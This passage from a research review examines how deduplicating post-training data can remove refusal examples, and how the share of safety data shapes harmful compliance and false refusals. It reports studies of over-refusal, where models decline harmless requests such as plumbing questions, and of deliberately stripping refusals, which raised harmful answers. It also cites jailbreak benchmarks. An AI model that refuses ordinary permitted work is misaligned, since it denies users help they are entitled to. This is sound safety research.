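The developers removed post-training examples with unclear licences, incomplete reasoning, wrong answers, mentions of other companies' models or too many Chinese characters. A repetition filter searched each response separately for sentences or paragraphs that occurred at least ten times, so it could not detect a refusal that recurred across examples. The developers also reduced the number of basic greetings. In the reinforcement-learning data, they allowed at most ten examples that mentioned any one fictional character, after finding one who appeared 1,284 times.

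One post-training filter, decontamination, did compare texts with one another. It removes training examples that overlap with test questions, so that test scores don't just measure recall. The Olmo developers followed the procedure of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project whose safety prompts they also reused. They removed an example if it contained at least half of the eight-token runs in a test question, but ignored matches on common generic phrases, which they identified by hand for each task. A developer deduplicating safety data could likewise ignore matches on stock refusal sentences.

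Unusually, the Olmo developers published how many examples from each source their filters kept for the reasoning model. The filters kept 89,642 of the 90,674 prompts (99%) from the three safety datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, but only 82,334 of 132,404 (62%) from two samples of WildChat. Most of the WildChat loss came from a step that, among other things, removed prompts and responses tagged as unsafe, so the filters probably removed many of the harmful requests that occurred in ordinary chat. Neither figure measures deduplication, but developers who deduplicate could publish the same kind of count.

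*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model built for agent work, also describes filtering without a near-duplicate step. Its SFT data was filtered with rules against endless repetition, harmful content and personal information, then checked for unnatural mixing of languages, and finally decontaminated, leaving 871,000 examples. The rule against harmful content might remove some safety examples, depending on whether it applies to the user's request or only to the response. The report does not specify which.

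Some developers keep safety data apart from the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed near-duplicates from the pretraining data, partly to limit memorization. For safety, they trained a second model from the same pretrained checkpoint, with its own SFT and reinforcement-learning data. They then combined the two models through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from its teachers' judgments of them.

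In such a design, a filter that runs only on the general data cannot remove safety examples. Deduplicating the safety data would still reduce the variety of what the safety teacher learns, but it might not reduce the weight of safety in the final model, because the developer sets that weight during distillation rather than by the number of examples. This is an inference from the design, which the report does not test.

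*Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe reasoning, pooled prompts from seven public collections, including BeaverTails and WildChat. It removed near-duplicates with MinHash because repeated prompts and lightly edited jailbreak templates could give too much weight to particular datasets or styles of attack, which is a good reason to deduplicate safety data. About 43,000 prompts remained, but the study does not report how many it started with. It used them to analyse and steer existing models, so it provides no evidence about refusals after training on filtered data.

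### What the keep rule can change

A rule for choosing which near-duplicates to keep can favour one kind of example over another only when a group of near-duplicates contains both kinds. If 50 refusals match only one another, deduplication keeps at least one, however low they all rank. The ranking determines which refusals are kept, and sometimes how many, but it can't replace them with non-refusals.

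The ranking in Llama 3 could have had only a limited effect on refusals, because deduplication removes a low-ranked example only if it resembles a higher-ranked one. A short stock refusal might well rank low on difficulty, since many harmful requests express a single intention, and it might also score poorly on instruction following. The riskiest case would be a contrast pair in which a harmless question gets a long, helpful answer and a similar harmful question gets a brief refusal. If the two dialogues were similar enough to match, deduplication would probably keep the helpful answer and remove the refusal.

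The earlier quality selection is more likely than deduplication to have removed safety examples, because it dropped low-scoring examples whether or not they had duplicates. Both points are inferences, since Meta doesn't report scores for refusals or a retention rate for any category.

Meta reported that a filter on its code data disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged each response on correctness and style, and Meta kept only the responses that passed on both. Test scores fell, mainly because of the lost challenging examples. Hard problems are more likely to get an imperfect solution, so filtering out imperfect responses also removed hard prompts. Something similar could happen to refusals if a filter scores how fully the response does what the user asked. But the code filter judged quality, not similarity, so this case shows only that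 uneven removal can happen in post-training and lower test scores.

The closest measurement of whether deduplication itself removes some kinds of examples more often than others uses pictures of people. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied SemDeDup, the embedding method of Abbas and colleagues, to images labelled for perceived gender, skin tone and age, and repeated the process with ten random seeds. The share of images labelled feminine, non-binary or other fell from 32.92% to 31.91%, and the shares for the less common skin-tone and age groups also fell by about a percentage point.

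If a group's share is p before filtering and p′ after, its retention rate relative to everyone else's is

[p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

For gender this gives 0.469/0.491 = 0.95, so images from the smaller group survived about 95% as often as the others. Slyman and colleagues do not isolate the cause of this small effect, but they note that a filter based on embeddings inherits the biases of the embedding model. Unlike images from the smaller groups, refusals are repetitive by design, so the result can't be used to estimate how many refusals a filter would remove.

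They also trained image-and-text models on a web dataset of about 375 million captioned images, before and after the same method had removed half of it. Accuracy on six standard tests changed by less than one percentage point, but the average gap in recognition between people who looked masculine and feminine grew by 9%, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin grew by 12%. The average gaps between age groups shrank. A developer who checks only general benchmarks after deduplicating could similarly miss a change in refusals.

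Their remedy was a different rule for choosing which near-duplicate to keep. For each set of near-duplicates, the program compares the images kept so far with 110 descriptions of people and finds the description they match least well. It then keeps the image from the set that best fits that description. In the labelled test, this raised the gender share from 31.91% to 32.29%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. A developer could write a similar rule that favours keeping rare types of harmful request.

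However, the rule works only within a cluster. Slyman and colleagues point out that if clustering has separated two groups, changing which example to keep from each cluster cannot change the balance between them. Refusals may well form their own clusters. A better keep rule could then preserve more varied refusals, but to keep a larger number, the developer would have to raise the similarity threshold or exempt refusals from the filter.

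### Whether later steps restore the loss

After filtering, developers usually decide how much of each source to use, and they may repeat a source that has become too small. Meta included some high-quality sources several times in Llama 3's final SFT mixture and reduced others, but it does not say how this affected refusals.

In the one documented case of restoring filtered examples, Meta revised the responses to some of the hardest coding problems until they passed the filter. It could do this because it had noticed the drop in test scores and still had the deleted prompts. To repair a loss of refusals, a developer would likewise need the deleted prompts and safety tests that cover the kinds of request that were removed.

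Olmo 3's developers tested sources one at a time by adding up to 100,000 examples from each category to a fixed base mixture and comparing the results. For the reasoning model, they then enlarged several mathematics, science and coding datasets by repeating prompts with different answers, but they did not enlarge the safety datasets this way.

A later training stage can also make up for examples lost in an earlier one. In the data for the Olmo 3 model that answers without extended reasoning, the three safety datasets supply about 5% of the SFT examples and about 10% of the preference pairs. The reinforcement-learning prompts have no safety category. If a filter had removed half of the safety examples from SFT, the preference stage would still have included about 27,000 pairs from the same sources. No one has tested whether those pairs would restore the original behaviour.

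### Deliberate removal of refusals

*The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) removes both duplicates and refusals, but in separate steps, so it doesn't directly test whether deduplication removes refusals more often than other examples. The researchers combined conversations from their chatbot app with a public instruction dataset. Removing whole chats that were exact or near duplicates cut the data by 17.4%. Removing what they call aligned answers, in which the assistant withholds the information the user asked for, took out about a third of the dataset.

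In the experiment, a model trained without the aligned answers scored 49.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 45.6 for a model trained with them. It also did better on three other tests of reasoning, reading and programming.

The experiment does not test the effect of deduplication, because it didn't vary the deduplication step. The step that removed refusals selected them by content, so it would remove a unique refusal and keep a repeated helpful answer. None of the four tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests, and the two training sets differed in size by about a third.

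The paper's figures give a rough bound on how many refusals the deduplication step removed. If a third of the chats left after deduplication contained aligned answers, they made up 27.5% of the original data. Even if all the deleted chats (17.4% of the data) had also contained aligned answers, 27.5/(27.5 + 17.4), or about 61%, of the aligned answers would have survived. The true retention rate is probably higher, since some of the deleted chats must not have contained aligned answers. The bound assumes that the steps ran in the order Bekbayev and colleagues describe.

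*WildTeaming at Scale* reports a similar deliberate removal and did measure its effect on safety. It used keywords to find and delete refusals in a general instruction dataset, because some responses refused at first and then complied. The trained model's rate of harmful answers to a set of direct requests rose from 20.8% to 59.1%. This shows what can happen when nearly all refusals are removed, but a similarity filter would normally leave at least one from each cluster.

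### Which premises are documented

Some developers run near-duplicate filters on post-training data that contains refusals. Bekbayev and colleagues filtered whole chats, and Meta filtered complete dialogues that very likely included some refusals. The published filter lists for Olmo 3 and Step 3.5 Flash include no near-duplicate step, and no source shows a developer running one on a dedicated safety dataset for SFT.

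The evidence that safety examples are more alike than others is strong for the prompts in AdvBench and the responses in WildJailbreak, but there is no comparison of whole conversations, the field that Meta and Bekbayev and colleagues both used. Such a comparison would take little compute. *INFUSER* has already run a near-duplicate search over the instruction data for Olmo 3, though only to find overlap with its own documents. A similar search for duplicates within the Olmo 3 data would give a retention rate for its 110,000 safety examples and for every other category.

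No published rule for choosing which post-training examples to keep gives refusals special protection, and no developer has reported losing refusals to deduplication. Filters could plausibly remove safety examples more often than others, and would almost certainly do so in a dataset like WildJailbreak if they compared only responses. No one has measured whether the filters that developers have described do this.

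## How the share of safety data affects refusals

If a filter removes safety examples more often than others, the new share follows from the two retention rates. Suppose a dataset has S safety examples and N others, and the filter keeps a fraction r_s of the safety examples and r_o of the others. The odds of safety to other data were S/N, and they become

(r_s × S) / (r_o × N) = (S/N) × (r_s / r_o)

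The filter therefore multiplies the odds by the ratio of the retention rates, whatever the size of the dataset.

In an invented dataset of 10,000 examples, 500 (5%) are safety examples. A filter that keeps 40% of the safety examples and 90% of the rest leaves 200 safety examples and 8,550 others. The odds (the ratio of safety examples to others) fall from 0.053 to 0.023, a factor of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and the safety share falls from 5% to 2.3%. The share falls by nearly the same factor as the odds when safety data are a small part of the mixture, but by less when they are a large part. For instance, WildJailbreak's harmful share falls from 51% to 28%, a factor of about 0.55, when the odds fall by a factor of about 0.38.

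The number of safety examples can change without the share changing. A filter that kept 40% of everything would leave the share at 5%, but with only 200 safety examples. The effect on training also depends on how long the developer trains the model. In the earlier example, the model trains on 40% as many refusals as before if the number of passes through the data is fixed. If the number of training steps is fixed, it trains on 46% as many, because it goes through the smaller dataset more times.

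### How the loss weights short refusals

A category's share of the examples can differ greatly from its share of the loss. Some training code averages the loss over all the response tokens in a batch, so a long answer counts for more than a short refusal. Other code averages over the tokens of each response first, which gives every example the same weight.

Suppose each refusal has 20 tokens and every other answer has 300. The 500 refusals are then 5% of the examples but only 0.35% of the response tokens. Filtering reduces their token share to 0.16%, and the odds are again 0.44 times what they were. The averaging method changes the refusals' initial share, but the proportional drop in the odds is the same as long as the filter removes short and long refusals equally often.

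In practice, deduplication may remove more short refusals than long ones, because stock refusals tend to be short and repetitive. Suppose 301 of the 500 refusals are the same 20-token sentence, and the other 199 are explained refusals of 100 tokens each. A filter that keeps one copy of the sentence and all the explained refusals retains 40% of the safety examples but 77% of their tokens. If the filter keeps 90% of the other data, the odds are multiplied by 0.44 when the code averages by example and by 0.85 when it averages by token.

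Token counts may understate the influence of short refusals, because a model largely commits to refusing in its first few words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence for this and analyzes only the first token of each response. Each response has one first token, so under token averaging refusals carry 5% of the weight on first tokens before filtering and 2.3% after. If the code averages each response separately, the first token of a 20-token refusal has 15 times the weight of the first token of a 300-token answer. Refusals then carry 44% of the weight on first tokens before filtering and 26% after. For short refusals, the choice of averaging method can matter more than the filter. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and no known experiment has tested it.

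### What happens as developers add safety examples

Several experiments vary the amount of safety data, and their results suggest what removing some of it might do. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so safety data made up 0.5% to 9% of the total. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

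Without any safety data, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Automatic harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, but false refusals increased. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was excessively cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues found similar reductions in harm with a larger LLaMA model and with Falcon, another open model.

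Meta ran a larger test for *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so the safety share ranged from zero to 10%. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably, the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. It refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

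More recently, Kim and Kim found that false refusals rose after refusals of direct harmful requests levelled off. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 to 2,048 safety examples, using either the refusal statement alone or the statement with its rationale.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered, statement only | Harmless requests answered, statement only | Harmful requests answered, with rationale | Harmless requests answered, with rationale |
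|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% | 2% | 39% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 1% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% | 0% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% | 0% | 35% |

The harmful requests are from AdvBench and the harmless ones from *XSTest*. With bare refusal statements, reducing the safety examples from 2,048 to 256 would triple the number of harmless requests answered and lower safety by about two percentage points. With rationales, the same reduction would make little difference to either. Safety data made up a fifth of the smallest mixture, which had 1,024 general examples, so even the lowest share tested here is well above the shares in most of the other experiments.

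AdvBench is also an easy test, since its requests are openly harmful. With 256 full refusals in its training data, the same model answered an average of 21% of the requests in four harder benchmarks, some of which use jailbreaks. A developer who tested only direct requests might conclude that most of the safety data was redundant, even though some of it was still needed for disguised requests.

In most of these experiments, the number of safety examples and their share rise together. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* by holding the number at 1,000 and setting the share to 10%, 20%, 50% or 80%. A larger share made the models safer and had an even bigger effect on how much of that safety survived later fine-tuning, though usefulness gradually declined as the share rose. The share therefore seems to have its own effect, so a filter that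 lowers it could leave a model whose refusals look adequate at first but disappear more easily with further training.

### Why false refusals rise too

Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* on newer models, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals (4.8% of the total). Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to about 75%. The models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts rose as training continued.

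Their explanation starts from how training on one prompt affects another. If the model trains on prompt x with response y, the probability that it gives the same response to a different prompt x′ changes by roughly

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and it stayed fairly stable during SFT. Training on a refusal of a harmful request therefore also makes the model more likely to refuse similar harmless requests. Removing refusals from the training data should make the model less likely to refuse either kind, though the experiment didn't test this.

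A developer can reduce false refusals without changing the share of safety data. Lu and colleagues added a training stage before SFT that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking prompts. After SFT with the same 1,000 refusals, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of false refusals, compared with 34% without the extra stage. Its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%.

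### The harmless examples matter as well

Training examples that are not refusals also affect how broadly a model refuses. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 training prompts that look harmful but are not. The answers help with the safe reading of each prompt and explain the risks of any unsafe one. When they added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 from the Tülu 3 instruction data, the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-3-8B answered at least partly rose from 45% to 65%. The model's scores on four safety tests did not fall.

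In the same study, the model responded safely to only 17% of AdvBench requests after training on reasoning examples with no added safety data. Adding 1,300 *FalseReject* examples that included reasoning raised the figure to 100%. Some safety behaviour can therefore come from examples that explain where a risk lies, even when the prompts are harmless. A developer who counted only refusals as safety data would miss how a filter affects these examples.

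Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the share of safety data is not enough to predict false refusals, in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts to be harmless while keeping as much of the original content as possible. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally. They then trained models to refuse the harmful prompts, using either 248 such matched examples or about 22,000 Alpaca examples as the harmless data.

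The results below are for a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had previously been removed:

| Harmless training data | Refused, ordinary requests (Koala) | Refused, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Refused, hard OR-Bench prompts | Not refused, harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57% | 96% | Nearly 100% | 1% |
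| 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

Counted by example, replacing 22,000 harmless examples with 248 multiplies the ratio of refusals to other data by about 89. False refusals still fell on every test, though they should have increased sharply if the share alone decided how often a model refuses harmless requests. The model also refused fewer harmful requests, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering. These rates come from keyword matching, which could have counted a refusal in unusual words as an answer.

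Refusals of ordinary requests were less common when the harmless examples closely matched the harmful ones. They rose from 21% to 55% when Xue and colleagues used looser paraphrases of the matched prompts, and to 60% with the loosest ones.

A filter that compares only prompts is therefore most likely to delete the most useful harmless examples. Losing them could increase false refusals even though the share of refusals hardly changes. This is an inference, because none of these studies deduplicated the matched examples.

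### Where the curve flattens

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, most of the reduction in harm came with the first 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the data), and adding more mainly made the model more cautious. The effect of losing safety examples therefore depends on how many the developer started with. The table applies the earlier example's retention rates of 40% and 90% to mixtures with 20,000 general examples.

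| Safety examples before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 300 | 120 | 1.5% | 0.7% |

If the dataset starts with 2,000 safety examples, the filter would probably make the model only slightly less safe on direct requests and reduce false refusals. If it starts with 1,000, the number left would be just below the range that was enough to reduce harm substantially. If it starts with 300, the filter would leave barely more than the smallest amount tested, and the model would probably comply with noticeably more harmful requests.

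These thresholds are only a rough guide. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to be comparably safe. The low safety score of Qwen2.5-1.5B in the experiment by Lu and colleagues is consistent with this. A filter that is harmless for a developer's largest model could therefore harm its smallest. Models probably also need more examples to learn to refuse jailbreaks than to refuse direct requests.

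The general data may also contain refusals. In the appendix to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model trained on Open Assistant conversations without a dedicated safety dataset. It gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the model trained on Alpaca. They infer that the conversations include some safety data. A count of labelled safety examples would not include such refusals, and a filter could remove them unnoticed.

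When safety data make up most of the mixture, the main risk is too little general data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% of the safety-training mixture for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. False refusals did not change steadily with the share, and the curve bent at 40% to 50% general data. In such a mixture, a filter that removed mostly ordinary conversations would raise the safety share and could increase false refusals.

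The experiments that add safety data mostly add more of the same mix, so their smaller sets have roughly the same composition as their larger ones. Deduplication instead removes the most repetitive examples. It should weaken refusals less than the curve suggests if it removes only copies, but may weaken them much more for any kind of request whose examples it removes almost entirely.

### Restoring the share after filtering

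A developer who notices the loss can restore the share easily. The required weight for each surviving safety example is the inverse of the ratio that lowered the odds:

w = r_o / r_s

In the example with 200 safety examples and 8,550 others, w = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The 200 safety examples then count as 450, which brings their share back to 450/(450 + 8,550) = 5%.

The developer can apply this weight by drawing 5% of the training examples from the safety data, regardless of how many safety examples are left. Another way is to include each safety example twice and a random quarter of them a third time. Multiplying the loss on each safety example by 2.25 has the same average effect without repeating any examples.

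Xue and colleagues give one measurement of what weighting can do. Their loss multiplies the refusal examples by α and the harmless examples by 1 − α:

L = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless answers)

After SFT with α = 1, which ignores the harmless examples, the model refused all the harmless rewrites of its harmful training prompts. With α = 0.2, it refused 71% of them. For the loosest paraphrases, the rate fell from 96% to 45%. Changing the weighting therefore reduced refusals considerably without deleting any data, though two values of α aren't enough to show how the refusal rate varies with α.

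Menezes and colleagues found that false refusals nearly doubled when general data fell from about 49% of their mixture to 10.6%. Restoring the general data reversed most of the increase.

Another approach is to change the deduplication step. *SoftDedup* (2024), a method for pretraining data, samples common text less often instead of deleting it. A developer who does delete duplicates could repeat the remaining examples according to how many duplicates each had, as *FineWeb2* did.

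Weighting by cluster size restores the frequency of a repeated response, however, whereas weighting by category restores the share of refusals in the data. Suppose that 301 of the 500 refusals use the same stock sentence and that a filter comparing only responses has kept one of them. Repeating that example 301 times would restore the stock sentence to its old frequency, but every copy would have the same prompt. Category weighting would instead give each of the 200 remaining refusals a weight of 2.25, so the stock sentence would almost disappear and the explained refusals would have more than twice as much influence. Some developers may prefer that result, because Kim and Kim found lower false refusal rates for large sets of refusals with rationales.

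A developer should also check safety examples before giving them more weight. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that already refused harmful requests on tasks such as mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The average success rate of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 20% to 7.5% with random examples from the Aegis dataset, but rose to 59% with random examples from BeaverTails. Many of the answers in BeaverTails are unsafe, so giving unchecked examples more weight could make the model less safe.

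### Requests that weighting cannot bring back

None of these methods recovers a prompt that the filter has deleted, because they only change the weights of prompts still in the dataset.

In WildJailbreak, a filter that compared only responses could delete every jailbreak and leave 50,050 plain harmful requests. Repeating these about 2.65 times each would restore the original number of harmful examples. A report on the data mixture would still show a 51% share of harmful examples, even though the dataset no longer contained any jailbreaks.

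Two experiments suggest that missing prompts can matter even when the refusals and their number stay the same or similar. In *DataRx*, the researchers divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired every prompt with the same refusal sentence. For all three models tested, training on the prompts the model had answered reduced harmful responses more than training on those it had refused. A filter that compared only responses would have treated all these examples as interchangeable.

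Bianchi and colleagues found that the form of the training requests also affects safety. They trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests written as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the models trained on instructions. A filter that kept the questions and removed the instructions could therefore weaken safety, even if the developer repeated the questions to restore the original share of safety data.

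Sampling evenly from each category of harm reduces the chance that weighting favours only a few kinds of request. In *DataRx*, harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 13.8% of the time when a 1% share of Aegis examples was chosen at random, and 5.7% when the same share was chosen this way. The procedure also discarded examples that were not refusals of harmful requests, so balancing the categories may explain only part of the improvement. Even sampling can also only draw from categories that still have examples.

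Adding more safety examples may not help if they lack variety. In some runs on the mathematics task, a larger share of Aegis data made the model less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them, but they did not isolate the cause.

To recover lost requests, a developer has to restore them from the filter's log, if there is one, or write new ones. It makes sense to choose a weight only after that, because the added examples also change the share of safety data.

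## What a model learns from a repeated refusal phrase

Deduplication can change the mix of wordings among the refusals in a dataset, as well as the number of refusals. If thousands of harmful prompts have the same one-sentence refusal as their response, a filter that compares responses removes nearly all the copies. Whether the model loses anything useful depends on what it would have learned from the repetition.

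It may have been teaching a shortcut. "How do I shoot someone?" is harmful because of its intent, but it also contains the word "shoot". Kim and Kim express this as

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x)

where x is a prompt, φ_sem(x) is the information about its intent and φ_surf(x) is the information in its surface wording. They offer the equation as a way of thinking about prompts and don't claim that a network stores the two parts separately. If "shoot" appears mainly in harmful training prompts, both parts predict the refusal. According to the shortcut hypothesis, a fixed opening makes the surface wording easier to rely on, because the model only has to learn that certain words in the prompt go with certain words at the start of the response. It may then refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A rationale that names the crime demands more of the model, which has to pick out what the user asked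 for.

### Separating the statement from the rationale

Kim and Kim tested the hypothesis by changing only the responses, not the prompts. They combined 256 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues with 1,024 general examples from Alpaca. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rewrote each refusal as one refusal statement followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. It then produced variants by moving or removing the statement, removing the rationale, or changing how explicitly the rationale named the request.

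They trained the pretrained models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for ten passes through each version of the data. The harmful test requests came from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Harmless requests that sound dangerous came from the safe half of XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
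|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Statement after the rationale | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale only, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Rationale only, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the refusal statement and keeping the rationale raised the share of harmless *XSTest* requests the model answered from 39% to 71%. The share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the MaliciousInstruct share rose from 0% to 2%, so the loss of safety was small with either judge.

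Removing the statement also helped the other three models, which gained 24 to 28 percentage points on *XSTest*. Larger models improved too, with Llama-3.1-70B rising from 50% to 75% and Qwen2.5-72B from 42% to 79%. The gain didn't depend on long responses. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the refusals averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 of the bare statements, and Llama-3.1-8B still answered 74% of the harmless *XSTest* requests.

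Jailbreaks did not expose a weakness in models trained without refusal statements. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B answered 20% of harmful requests after training on rationales alone, 21% after training on statements with rationales, and 25% after training on bare statements. For Mistral, the figures were 15%, 16% and 27%. In these two models, rationales seem to have contributed more to jailbreak resistance than statements did. The differences were much smaller in Gemma and Qwen.

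The size of the effect on harmless requests depends partly on how Kim and Kim defined a refusal. For these requests, their judge counted any response containing a refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the response went on to help. In one example, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football, and the model apologizes for having no physical abilities before offering tips. Training on apologetic openings probably makes such responses more common, so some of the gap may come from needless apologies rather than withheld help. Human raters agreed closely with the judge, but they rated only responses from the model trained on rationales alone.

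### Fifteen statements and a polite greeting

The harm could come from the refusal statement itself or from its repetition. To separate these possible causes, Kim and Kim wrote 15 statements in different styles, such as "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request", and combined them with the same rationales. With 256 refusals, each statement would appear about 17 times. In another version, they began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing.

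The table shows the share of harmless *XSTest* requests answered, with the share of harmful AdvBench requests answered in brackets.

| Model | Original statements | 15 varied statements | "Thank you for asking!" | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% (2%) | 55% (2%) | 44% (2%) | 71% (2%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 49% (1%) | 63% (10%) | 55% (3%) | 75% (4%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% (1%) | 44% (6%) | 51% (1%) | 68% (0%) |
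| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% (2%) | 43% (4%) | 54% (1%) | 65% (3%) |

The neutral greeting produced many false refusals in all four models. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, a model trained with the greeting thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a professional. The model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The greeting appeared only before refusals, so the models probably learned to associate it with refusing. Replacing "I'm sorry" with another fixed phrase is therefore unlikely to help much.

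Varying the statements gave less consistent results. The share of harmless requests answered rose by 16 points for Llama and 14 for Mistral, but didn't improve for Gemma. Three of the four models also answered more harmful requests, and Mistral's rate on AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%. Varied wording can apparently weaken refusal as well as the shortcut.

The original statements also weren't all the same sentence. The rewriting prompt required Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to preserve the existing wording, so one refusal declines to help with "inappropriate or illegal activities" and another declines to give instructions for putting a fork in a microwave. The experiment therefore compares formulaic wording with deliberately varied wording. It doesn't measure the effect of repeating one identical sentence after every harmful prompt, which is the case a response filter changes most.

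Results for larger safety sets suggest that repeating the refusal statement does further damage. False refusals rose as Kim and Kim added more bare statements, but not when they used rationales alone. With only rationales, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% to 75% of the harmless *XSTest* requests, regardless of the number of safety examples.

### Words that trigger a refusal

If the shortcut depends on particular words, attaching refusal statements to one word should increase false refusals mainly for that word. Kim and Kim chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They made five versions of the training data, each with refusal statements only on the 51 or so examples whose prompts contained one of these words. All other refusals were rationales alone. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. These are the shares that Llama-3.1-8B answered:

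| Word in the harmless prompt | No refusal statements in training | Statements attached to the same word | Statements attached to a different word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For four of the words, the model answered fewer prompts mainly when the statements had appeared with that word in training. The drop for "kill" was only three prompts out of 50, but all four models showed the same pattern.

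The effect was less specific to the word for "money". Llama answered 18 percentage points fewer of the money prompts when the statements accompanied any other word, and only a further six points fewer when they accompanied "money", so most of the drop can't come from a link between the word and the phrase. Gemma showed wider spillover, answering 50% of the "steal" prompts without any statements, 36% to 42% when they accompanied another word, and 24% when they accompanied "steal". About 50 refusal statements were enough to make some models more cautious in general, as well as more sensitive to one word.

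In a second analysis, Kim and Kim examined which parts of a prompt influenced the first word of the response. They blanked out one token of the prompt at a time, measured how the model's prediction changed, and inspected the results for 79 *XSTest* prompts by hand. The influential parts were relevant to the prompt's meaning in 78 cases after training on rationales alone, but in only seven after training with statements. In the other 72 cases after training with statements, the influential part was either a risky-sounding word (48 cases) or uninformative (24 cases).

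Xue and colleagues found related evidence with different training data. They point out that "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", which training also pairs with a refusal. They compared a trained model's internal activity on ordinary requests with its activity on harmless rewrites of the harmful training prompts. The two were more similar when the model refused an ordinary request than when it answered one. This supports the idea that harmless content in a harmful prompt can come to trigger refusals. The researchers changed the prompts and not the refusals, so they didn't test whether a repeated response makes the problem worse.

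### How much a stock phrase can do

A stock phrase is enough to teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests, as the AdvBench results for bare statements show. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) help explain why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Two chat models they tested, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, began about 96% of their responses to harmful requests with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

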